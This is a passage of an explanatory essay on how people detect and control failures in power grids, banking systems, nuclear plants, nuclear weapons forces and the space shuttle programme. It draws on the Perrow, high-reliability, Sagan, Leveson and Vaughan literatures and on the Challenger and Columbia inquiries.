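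Stricter enforcement could have corrected the settings that broke the rules, but correcting the rules themselves required someone to understand how solar plants, hand-operated reactors and the procedure against oscillations would interact. The panel says the remedies are already technically available, so physics did not prevent a solution. An alert operator in Ohio would have had an hour to act after the first FirstEnergy line failed. In Spain, only 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the separation from France. That was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem and choose a response, so control depended almost entirely on what engineers and regulators had arranged beforehand.

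### Three banks and a bad loan

Banks depend on each other through debts. In one example, bank B has lent 10 to bank A, and bank C has lent 10 to B. A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners after it had paid everyone else.

| Bank | Loans to customers | Lent to another bank | Deposits | Owed to another bank | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 87 | 10 | 3 |
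| C | 90 | 10 | 95 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose A's customers fail to repay loans worth 10. A now has 90 and owes 96. If its depositors get their money first, only 4 is left for B, which loses 6. That is more than B's capital, so B can repay only 7 of the 10 it owes C. C loses 3 and survives with capital of 2. A supervisor who examined B's loans to its own customers would have found nothing wrong, but with the table she could have predicted B's failure.

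Now suppose that failed banks must sell their loans quickly, for 10 per cent less than they are worth. A gets 81, which does not cover its deposits, so B receives nothing. B also gets 81 and has nothing left for C, which loses 10 and fails too. If C then has to sell its loans, a loss of 10 grows to 37. The debts are the same in both cases, so the supervisor can't tell from the table alone whether C will survive. She also needs to know what price the loans would fetch, which depends on who else is selling.

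Forced sales can link banks that owe each other nothing. If two banks hold the same securities and one has to sell, the price falls and the other bank's holdings lose value. A complete map of debts between banks would not show this connection.

### What supervisors knew before 2008

Some central banks had already estimated tables like this one and simulated bank failures. In *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (2006), Elsinger, Lehar and Summer found that the failure of one Austrian bank rarely caused others to fail through unpaid debts. Similar investments were a more likely cause of banks getting into trouble together.

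Supervisors knew much less about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Firms arranged most of them privately, and no authority had a full record. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had about 900,000 derivative contracts when it failed in September 2008. The next day, the US government rescued the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover losses on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities held by other firms. Meanwhile, a money-market fund that had lent Lehman $785 million could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors then withdrew money from similar funds, including some that had lent Lehman nothing.

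The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, concluded in 2011 that policymakers had lacked a clear grasp of the financial system they oversaw. But its majority also said that regulators had the power to protect that system and had often chosen not to use it.

The financial crisis was partly a failure to see interdependence, but supervisors could have seen some of the danger in the balance sheets of individual banks. In *Risk Off*, a speech he gave while at the Bank of England, Haldane said that assets in the global banking system had reached more than 40 times banks' equity before the crisis. At 40 times, a 2.5 per cent fall in the value of a bank's assets wipes out its capital.

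### Data offices and stress tests

Congress created the Office of Financial Research in 2010 to collect data from across the financial system. Governments also introduced a standard code to identify each firm and required firms to report derivatives to central databases. The data were still incomplete in March 2021, when the investment firm Archegos collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. Archegos had made similar bets through several banks, none of which could see its whole position. American reporting rules for the type of derivative it used took effect only that November.

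Supervisors have also learned from stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis. In early 2009, American supervisors tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against a deep recession. They found that ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, and required them to raise it. The calculation mattered because the supervisors who made it had the authority to make banks act on the result.

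Most stress tests examine banks one at a time and include only a few of the effects that banks have on each other. The Bank of England tried to capture more of these effects in an exercise that ended in 2024. It asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a market shock, worked out what their combined responses would do to markets, and then asked them again.

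The usefulness of a stress test depends on its scenario. The Belgian–French bank Dexia passed the European stress test in July 2011 and needed rescuing that October. Supervisors can also identify a problem and fail to stop it. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

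### Simple rules or detailed ones

Haldane later questioned whether regulators should try to model the financial system in such detail. In *The Dog and the Frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that bank regulators should rely on simple rules because crises are too rare to provide the data that complex models need. Their example was a dog, which can catch a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without the Newton's laws and measurements of wind and spin that a physicist would need to work out the catch.

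Their main target was the way regulators decide how much capital a bank must have. Under international rules, each asset has a risk weight, and large banks may use their own models to set many of these weights. Suppose a bank has 50 in loans weighted at 20 per cent and 50 in loans weighted at 100 per cent. Its risk-weighted assets are 60, so a requirement of 8 per cent means capital of 4.8. If the bank's model cuts the higher weight to 50 per cent, the requirement falls to 2.8, although the loans have not changed. A leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, without risk weights, so a minimum of 4 per cent would require capital of 4 in both cases.

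Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so a supervisor who requires enough of it needs to know less about how the next crisis will spread. If bank B in the earlier example had started with capital of 7 and deposits of 83, it would have survived A's failure in the first case, and C would have lost nothing.

Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 of the world's largest banks as they stood at the end of 2006. Leverage ratios distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived, but risk-weighted ratios did not reliably do so. This is good evidence that the weights were misleading in 2006, but it comes from a single crisis. Most of these banks had no binding leverage limit at the time, so they had less reason to manipulate the ratio. The leverage ratio might have predicted failure less well if regulators had been enforcing a limit on it.

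Critics of simple rules reply that banks can easily game them by changing their behaviour. A bank that must hold capital equal to 4% of its assets, however risky they are, has a reason to replace safe government bonds with risky property loans, which pay more. It may also hide assets. At the end of two quarters in 2008, Lehman used a transaction called Repo 105 to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet for a few days and so report lower leverage. Even honest accountants can disagree about a bank's leverage ratio. The Adam Smith Institute's *The Average Leverage Ratio across the UK Banking System* counts at least five different estimates for British banks in 2007.

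But detailed rules offer at least as many opportunities for gaming, as the risk-weight example shows. International regulators have since adopted both kinds of rule, with a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent alongside the risk-weighted requirement. A bank that understates its risk weights may hit the leverage limit, while one that moves into riskier assets needs more capital under the risk-weighted rule. Neither rule helps if the bank overstates what its assets are worth, so supervisors still need staff who can check the valuations.

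## Field studies of organisations that run hazardous systems

Models of banks and power grids show how failures can spread, but not how control-room staff respond. Social scientists began studying these responses closely around 1980 and came to opposing conclusions. Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well their owners run them. Todd La Porte, who had earlier written about organised social complexity, joined a group that studied organisations with very few accidents and attributed their safety to the way they worked.

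### Normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, published it in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984) and summarised it in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators, so builders add backups and alarms. Occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw, defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. Perrow calls this a system accident, and it is "normal" because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it happens very rarely.

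Tight coupling and interactive complexity together make a system prone to such accidents. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in unfamiliar ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can look like a fault in the second. Perrow contrasts these systems with linear ones, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle holds up the later stations and everyone can see why.

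He argued that each property requires a different distribution of authority. In a tightly coupled system there is no time for discussion, and only people at the top can see the whole, so they must give orders that everyone else follows at once. In a complex system, only the operators nearest the trouble can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, so they must be free to investigate and improvise. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs both arrangements.

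| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways: central command | Nuclear plants, aircraft: central command and local discretion |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing: either | Universities: local discretion |

Perrow doubted that any organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time. He found that those running risky systems usually erred towards central command.

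Perrow's classification of industries is the weakest part of his theory. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes his admission that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. If so, the classification cannot also explain the accidents. The paper adds that commercial aviation, which he classed as dangerous, is very safe, while mining, which he classed as loosely coupled, has killed many people. Perrow can answer that most mining accidents come from the failure of a single component, which his theory does not cover.

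### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. With less heat carried away, the water that cooled the reactor grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

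The control room had many instruments, but some were misleading and others seemed to contradict each other. For example, pressure in the reactor was low, while readings from the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, were high and rising.

| What the instruments showed | What operators believed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The light for the relief valve indicated "closed" | The valve had closed | The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close |
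| The pipe below the valve was hot | The valve had been leaking slightly for weeks | Cooling water was pouring out |
| The water level in the pressurizer was high and rising | The system had too much water | Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank |
| No instrument measured the water level in the core | Water covered the core | The core was beginning to boil dry |

Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing water into the reactor. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid", because that could damage the plant, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. By then the core was badly damaged. More than half of it melted, but little radioactivity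 escaped.

The commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident put most of the blame on the operators. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow replied that they had done what some experts had recommended months before, and that their decision counted as an error only once someone had worked out what had happened. In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow says the operators had been trained to cut the flow of cooling water. The manufacturer's training department, however, had assured its engineers that it taught operators not to do this when a reactor was losing coolant. Perrow argued that such an accident gives no usable warning, because nobody can recognise the signs until afterwards.

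Two engineers had recognised the danger before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Carlyle Michelson of the Tennessee Valley Authority described almost the same sequence of events in a report that reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in November 1977 and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, the following April. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its capacity, and the operators found the fault before it damaged the core. The manufacturer sent an engineer to investigate, who then suggested warning every plant with similar equipment.

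His colleagues took up the suggestion, but their memo went to a customer service department, whose staff worried more about power cuts than about melted fuel. It sat there for months. When an engineer finally asked the department's manager about it by the water cooler, the manager said there was no problem and hurried off to a meeting. The manufacturer warned other plants only after the accident.

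Perrow's better argument is that people cannot attend to every warning. Power companies sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of unusual events a year, and the NRC had no good way to analyse them. Even operators who had read the memo would have needed to know what kind of accident they were in before they could apply it. The new instructions written after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the industry revised them to be closer to the old ones.

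This shows how hard the problem was, but not that the accident was inevitable. A light that reported the valve's true position would probably have prevented it. The engineers who understood the danger had no authority to alert the plants, as in the example of the shared pipe. Three Mile Island is therefore better evidence that knowledge and authority are both needed than that neither helps.

Normal accident theory also doesn't explain most of the best-known disasters since. Perrow counts the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as avoidable results of large mistakes. He adds Fukushima in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, where he reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe. Even Three Mile Island may not qualify by that standard, because he also writes that people at all levels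 of the company did not seem to have tried very hard.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the mid-1980s, La Porte and his colleagues Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought nearly impossible. They chose American air traffic control, two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity company that ran a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The researchers sat in control rooms, went to sea during training exercises, interviewed people of every rank and gave out questionnaires. The psychologist Karl Weick worked with them on the carriers and supplied much of the theory.

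An aircraft carrier lands a plane about once a minute on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Most of its crew are very young, and most leave within a few years. The researchers found that authority changed with the situation. In quiet periods, people followed rank and written procedures. When the pace rose, senior officers deferred to whoever knew most about the task, even someone far below them in rank. For certain emergencies, everyone had a rehearsed role. La Porte and Paula Consolini described the same shift among air traffic controllers in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). As traffic built up, colleagues gathered behind the busiest controller to watch for conflicts he might miss.

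Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck could call off a landing. At least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, the wires that stop each aircraft. Anyone who noticed a problem was responsible for it until they solved it or passed it to someone who could. The organisations also rewarded people who admitted mistakes. When a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine might have sucked it in, the crew sent airborne planes to land elsewhere until they found it. The sailor's superiors commended him at a ceremony the next day.

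Diablo Canyon relied much more on written procedures. It had several thousand, but the political scientist Paul Schulman found that staff revised them constantly and distrusted anyone who thought the plant held no more surprises.

In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), Weick answered Perrow's dilemma by arguing that an organisation can centralise its assumptions while decentralising its decisions. If training gives everyone the same priorities and the same understanding of how the system works, people can act alone and their actions will still fit together. Headquarters exercises its authority beforehand, through selection and training, and the people on the spot make the decisions when there is no time to ask.

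Relying on a shared understanding works only if that understanding is correct. The operators at Three Mile Island had the same training and interpreted the pressurizer level the same way, so none of them challenged the decision to cut the flow of cooling water to the reactor.

### The problem of choosing the safe ones

The researchers chose these organisations partly because they had good records, so the studies cannot show that the practices caused the records. Suppose that 100 organisations run dangerous equipment, that 80 of them hold weekly drills, and that the drills have no effect. Researchers who visit the ten with the best records will find drills at about eight of them, and may conclude that drills caused the good records. To learn whether drills matter, they would also have to visit organisations with bad records.

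Perrow's approach has the opposite fault, since he started from accidents. He criticised accident investigators for blaming conditions A and B without checking how many plants had both but no accident. The same objection applies to his own explanation of accidents by complexity and tight coupling.

It is unclear which organisations count as highly reliable. Under Roberts's test, an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that almost any organisation could pass. An aircraft carrier with 100 landings a day has 36,500 chances for a crash each year, so it would pass even if a plane crashed every month. They add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities, and they recommend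 comparing rates for the same activity over the same period.

The setting may also have made safety easier. The researchers watched carriers only in peacetime, when the crew could postpone flying in bad weather with little consequence. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, whereas a chemical company has to sell chemicals, so its managers must choose between safety and output much more often. La Porte and Consolini also wrote that people in the organisations they studied knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing". The success of these organisations therefore doesn't show what good organisation can achieve without technical understanding.

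### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used declassified documents and interviews to reconstruct accidents and close calls in the forces that controlled American nuclear weapons.

Both theories predicted that an accidental nuclear war would be very unlikely in any one year, so its absence could not show which was right. Their predictions differed in the details. According to *High reliability organizations*, the optimists held that a well-designed organisation can make up for the failings of its members. The nuclear forces seemed to have everything such an organisation needs, including leaders who feared an accident, plenty of money, backups, strict discipline and constant training. If the optimists were right, dangerous incidents should have been few, designed safeguards should have stopped them, and the forces should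 have learned from each one. If Perrow was right, Sagan should have found failures combining in ways nobody had planned for, safeguards causing some of the trouble, and officials hiding mistakes or drawing the wrong lessons.

Several of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun and were moving down the runway when an officer drove out, flashing his car's lights, to stop them.

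Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida near Tampa. A satellite had come over the horizon just as they were running a test tape that simulated such an attack. Their superiors learned of the mistake only after the expected time of impact had passed without an explosion.

In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The bomber had been circling to watch Thule's early-warning radar station, so that its crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked if the radar went silent. Sagan pointed out that this safeguard against false alarms could itself have caused one. If the plane had hit the radar station and one of its bombs had exploded,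 commanders would have lost contact with both and might have concluded that an attack had begun.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, and he added two causes that Perrow had neglected: officials had limited time and attention, and each unit had its own interests to protect. According to Perrow's summary, these interests made training less effective and often stopped the forces from learning from accidents.

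An obvious objection to Sagan's argument is that no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident and no false alarm has started a war. Leveson and colleagues observe that the same close calls could show either how lucky people were or how well the system protected them. Sagan answered that a clean record over a few decades is weak evidence about a rare event, and that several of the incidents ended safely for reasons no one had planned. His first point is sound, since even with a 1 per cent risk of accidental war each year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 1993 without one would have been 62 per cent.

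The second point depends on what kept each incident from becoming worse. At Thule it was luck, because the bomber could have crashed on the base. At Volk Field it was an officer who was close to the problem and acted without waiting for orders, much as the high-reliability researchers would expect. Near Goldsboro, North Carolina, where a B-52 broke up in 1961, it was a low-voltage switch. A safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories later judged that this switch alone had prevented a nuclear explosion, because the other three safety mechanisms on one of the bombs no longer gave any protection.

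La Porte objected in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had described how some successful organisations work and had never claimed that their practices were enough to prevent accidents. That defence is fair, but it means the group's work provides little evidence about whether a new organisation that copied those practices would be safe. Sagan's method is also biased, because anyone who searches decades of military records for close calls will find some. Without a count from comparable organisations, it is hard to tell whether the nuclear forces had many or few.

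### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both sides wrongly assumed that accidents begin when something fails, and so argued about whether organisations can make failures rare enough. Reliability and safety are different properties. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses.

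The Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999, shows the difference between reliability and safety. When it unfolded its legs during descent, sensors in the legs gave a brief signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated this signal as a landing and switched off the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications, and more reliable versions of them would have crashed in the same way. Conversely, a system can be safe but unreliable, like a factory that never opens.

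Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst starts with a loss to prevent and states the limits that the system must stay within. She then draws every controller, from software to government agencies, with the orders each one gives and the information it gets back. Every controller acts on some picture of what it controls, and many accidents happen when that picture is wrong. (Leveson and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby for the claim that a controller must contain a model. Their theorem doesn't prove this, but the operators at Three Mile Island show why a wrong picture matters.)

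Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, illustrates the method with a fictional version of the American missile-defence system, which government analysts had studied in this way in 2005. The hazard is the launch of an interceptor when there is no threat. It can be followed upwards:

1. A launch station prepares to fire when it receives the command "Fire Enable". It must never receive that command when there is nothing to shoot at.
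2. A computer sends the command if an operator has authorised firing and the computer has at least one "active" track, meaning an object that it is following.
3. The operators choose what makes a track inactive, such as a long period without radar contact. They can switch off all the criteria, and then an old track stays active indefinitely. If someone authorises firing by mistake, the launch station gets ready to fire at an empty sky.
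4. Commanders write the operators' procedures and learn how well these work from reports and exercises. They will not discover the problem unless an exercise happens to use those settings.
5. In a civilian industry, the next level would be a regulator. It could require the designers to prove that no choice of settings keeps a dead track active, and it would need reports from the field to know whether they had succeeded.

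Nothing has broken at any level. An inspector who tested the launch station, the computer and the operators separately would have passed all three.

Leveson also explains when it is safe to delegate authority. The sailor who calls off a landing can only stop it, which is almost always safe, so he doesn't need to know what the rest of the ship is doing. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway. He still needs the authority to abandon the landing, but only someone who can see the whole airport can make it safe, by changing the procedures or the runways. This resolves part of Perrow's dilemma, since an organisation can let people act alone wherever their actions cannot cause harm elsewhere.

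The method finds problems that component tests miss, but there is less evidence that it prevents more accidents than other methods. Leveson says evaluations favour it, but much of the published support comes from her own group. The theory behind it is also hard to refute, because after any accident an analyst can say that some control was inadequate. A stronger test would give the same designs to teams using different methods and count how many of the faults that later appeared each team had predicted. The method organises technical understanding but cannot replace it, because the analyst needs an accurate drawing of the system to begin with.

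### Making the system simpler

Perrow and Leveson disagree about whether accidents are inevitable, but both recommend building simpler, less tightly coupled systems. Perrow wanted society to abandon the most dangerous systems it could not redesign, including existing nuclear power plants. *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) proposes dividing other systems into units joined by links that people monitor. Leveson and colleagues rank backups among the least effective and most expensive safety measures. They prefer to remove the hazard, for instance by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one.

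The gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984 was an intermediate, which the plant made and then used to make its final product. The plant kept tonnes of it in tanks. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the gas as fast as it made it, far less could have leaked, even with poor inspectors and confused operators.

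Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft well apart. If one aircraft is five nautical miles behind another and flying 30 knots faster, a controller has ten minutes to notice before the faster aircraft catches up. Leveson and colleagues use this to argue that the high-reliability studies never tested Perrow's theory, because the systems they examined were not tightly coupled.

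Leveson gives similar reasons for the absence of accidental nuclear explosions. Designers of American weapons relied on simple mechanical devices and three principles. Isolation keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. Incompatibility means the bomb arms only on a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Inoperability means the parts needed for detonation stop working in a fire or crash before the protective parts do. Simple mechanical devices can be checked thoroughly, while millions of lines of software cannot.

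She advises the designers of future nuclear command systems to remove every function they do not need, to use hardware instead of software where they can, and to keep out artificial intelligence, because she thinks nobody can verify its behaviour well enough. But she accepts that these systems will contain much more software than before and therefore also need better methods of analysis. She doubts that the US Department of Defense will give up new technology for the sake of simplicity.

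Simple designs usually perform less well. Perrow reports that Canadian reactors are said to be more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. Air traffic control changed so little in 30 years that it struggled to handle more flights. A simpler system reduces the need for both oversight and understanding, because fewer things can go wrong and people have more time to respond. But designers still have to know which links are dangerous before they can remove them, and someone must have the authority to reject a profitable feature before it causes an accident.

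## What accident investigations found

A public inquiry can demand documents and question witnesses, so it can often establish who knew about a danger before an accident and who had the authority to act. Inquiries did this in detail for the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The table shows how far people got through the four steps of control in each case.

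| Accident | Detection | Diagnosis | Decision | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers had seen damaged seals since 1981 | Incomplete | Managers chose to launch | Easy: postpone the launch |
| Columbia, 2003 | Cameras filmed the impact | Managers refused requests for photographs | Managers took no action | Difficult, perhaps impossible |
| 737 MAX, first crash, 2018 | The regulator missed how the software had changed | Nobody outside Boeing had the full picture | None | Pilots had minutes |
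| 737 MAX, second crash, 2019 | The first crash revealed the fault | Largely complete | The regulator let the aircraft fly | Easy: ground the fleet |
| Fukushima, 2011 | The operator had calculated a very high tsunami | Experts disagreed about its likelihood | The operator asked for more study | Slow: years for a sea wall |

### Challenger

The space shuttle launched with a solid-fuel booster on each side of its fuel tank. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and at every joint two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, were meant to keep hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986, gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch. All seven people on board died.

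The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, traced evidence of the fault to a 1977 test. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze each joint shut. In the test, the metal parts bent away from each other and loosened the seal. Thiokol did not think this would cause serious problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted a redesign. They warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure in a January 1978 memo, and investigators found no reply to it.

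On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas partly burned away one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints, which nobody had expected. Thiokol and NASA then worked out how much damage a ring could survive. In 1984, their analysis put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a test ring had held with 0.095 inches cut away, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985, a ring in a booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal. Marshall then made the seals a formal reason not to launch, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the restriction for six flights in a row, and the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch did not know it existed.

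The day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which had left black soot between the rings. Others replied that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. The managers looked only at the seven flights with damaged rings and saw no connection with temperature. The connection appears once the undamaged flights are added:

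| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because investigators chose the dividing line after the accident. Still, the managers had left out the flights without damage, which is the same mistake a researcher makes by studying only accidents.

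Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, could not say how much the cold would slow the seal, though he had been trying to get the data since October. Marshall normally made Thiokol prove that a booster was ready, but that night the engineers were trying to prove that it would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out at a hearing that they could not have proved this, since five of the six joints of that type held. A senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then recommended launching, against their engineers' advice.

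Several people could have stopped the Challenger launch. A senior Marshall engineer had said he would not recommend a launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company had a veto. The launch director testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he would have waited for the temperature to reach 53°F if he had known of the engineers' concerns. But Marshall's shuttle manager chose not to inform the two levels of management above him, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its advice to accommodate a major customer.

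It also found that neither organisation fully understood how the seal worked. A better understanding would have strengthened the engineers' case, but NASA could have waited for a warmer day without that understanding, because a shuttle is safe on its launch pad.

### Two estimates of the same risk

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

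The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster. The chance of two or more disasters would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate of the risk, and 39 per cent under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before Challenger could not have shown which estimate was right, because even with a risk of 1 in 100 there is a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

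Engineers disagreed about how often the shuttle's main engines would fail. Those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, and those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. The record of earlier rockets, with 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, was a better guide, but NASA officials set it aside because those rockets had carried no crew. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate of solid-fuel rockets just below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) describes a contractor's study that put the boosters' failure rate at about 1 in 40. The NASA office that had paid for the study assumed 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 instead.

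Feynman also objected to managers' claim of a safety factor of three, which they based on gas having burned into a ring to only a third of the depth at which the ring would fail. Engineers build a bridge to carry three times its expected load so that it can survive surprises. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

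### The normalisation of deviance

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" to explain how competent people can come to accept such damage. They find that something is not working as designed, decide after some analysis that the problem is acceptable, and treat the next occurrence as normal. At NASA, a flight without damage often followed one with damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. One of the worst cases followed unusually cold weather that they did not expect to recur. Minor damage became so common that it seemed normal for the joint.

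NASA had four levels of review before each launch, but the upper levels relied on analysis from the project staff who had accepted the damage, so the four levels would mostly miss the same problems. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The division of work is enough to keep overseers from seeing how serious a problem is, even when nobody hides anything.

*System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) disputes the popular account that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. NASA's rules required managers to report critical problems, but the managers had already classed the seals as an acceptable risk, so they saw nothing they had to report. Vaughan adds that some data on Thiokol's charts contradicted the 53°F limit. Her account explains well why managers accepted seal damage for years, but it is less convincing about the night before the launch. NASA had listed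 the seals since December 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and the engineers who knew them best were asking for a delay.

### Columbia

Foam insulation covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and pieces of it often came off during launch. On 16 January 2003, a large piece hit Columbia's left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

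The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found the same pattern as before Challenger. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but NASA came to treat them as a maintenance problem because staff replaced damaged tiles after every flight. In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later struck Columbia. Managers gave that event a lower status than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

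Engineers knew about the strike on Columbia the day after launch and wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled one request to the Department of Defense because it had not gone through the proper channels. They asked another team to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures, which the engineers could hardly do without seeing the damage. Analysts at Boeing, a contractor, estimated the damage with a computer model, but the impact was 400 times outside the model's validated range. The engineers reported that their result was uncertain, but the manager who briefed senior managers on it left out the uncertainty. Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but they only listened and agreed.

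According to Vaughan, managers refused the pictures partly because they believed nothing could be done about any damage. But NASA engineers later calculated, at the Board's request, that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had confirmed the damage within about a week.

The Board called for an independent technical authority, funded from outside the shuttle programme, which would set technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA had created a new safety office after Challenger, but, as Vaughan explains, safety staff at the centres still depended on money from the activities they oversaw. The technical authority was a better idea because people who could analyse the problem themselves would have the power to refuse a waiver. NASA adopted a version of it, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss. This is weak evidence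 that the change worked, since so short a run of safe flights was likely even without it.

The Board's endorsement of Vaughan's theory is not independent confirmation, because she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer on the plane's tail. The software helped Boeing certify the aircraft as a variant of the existing 737 and spare airlines expensive simulator training.

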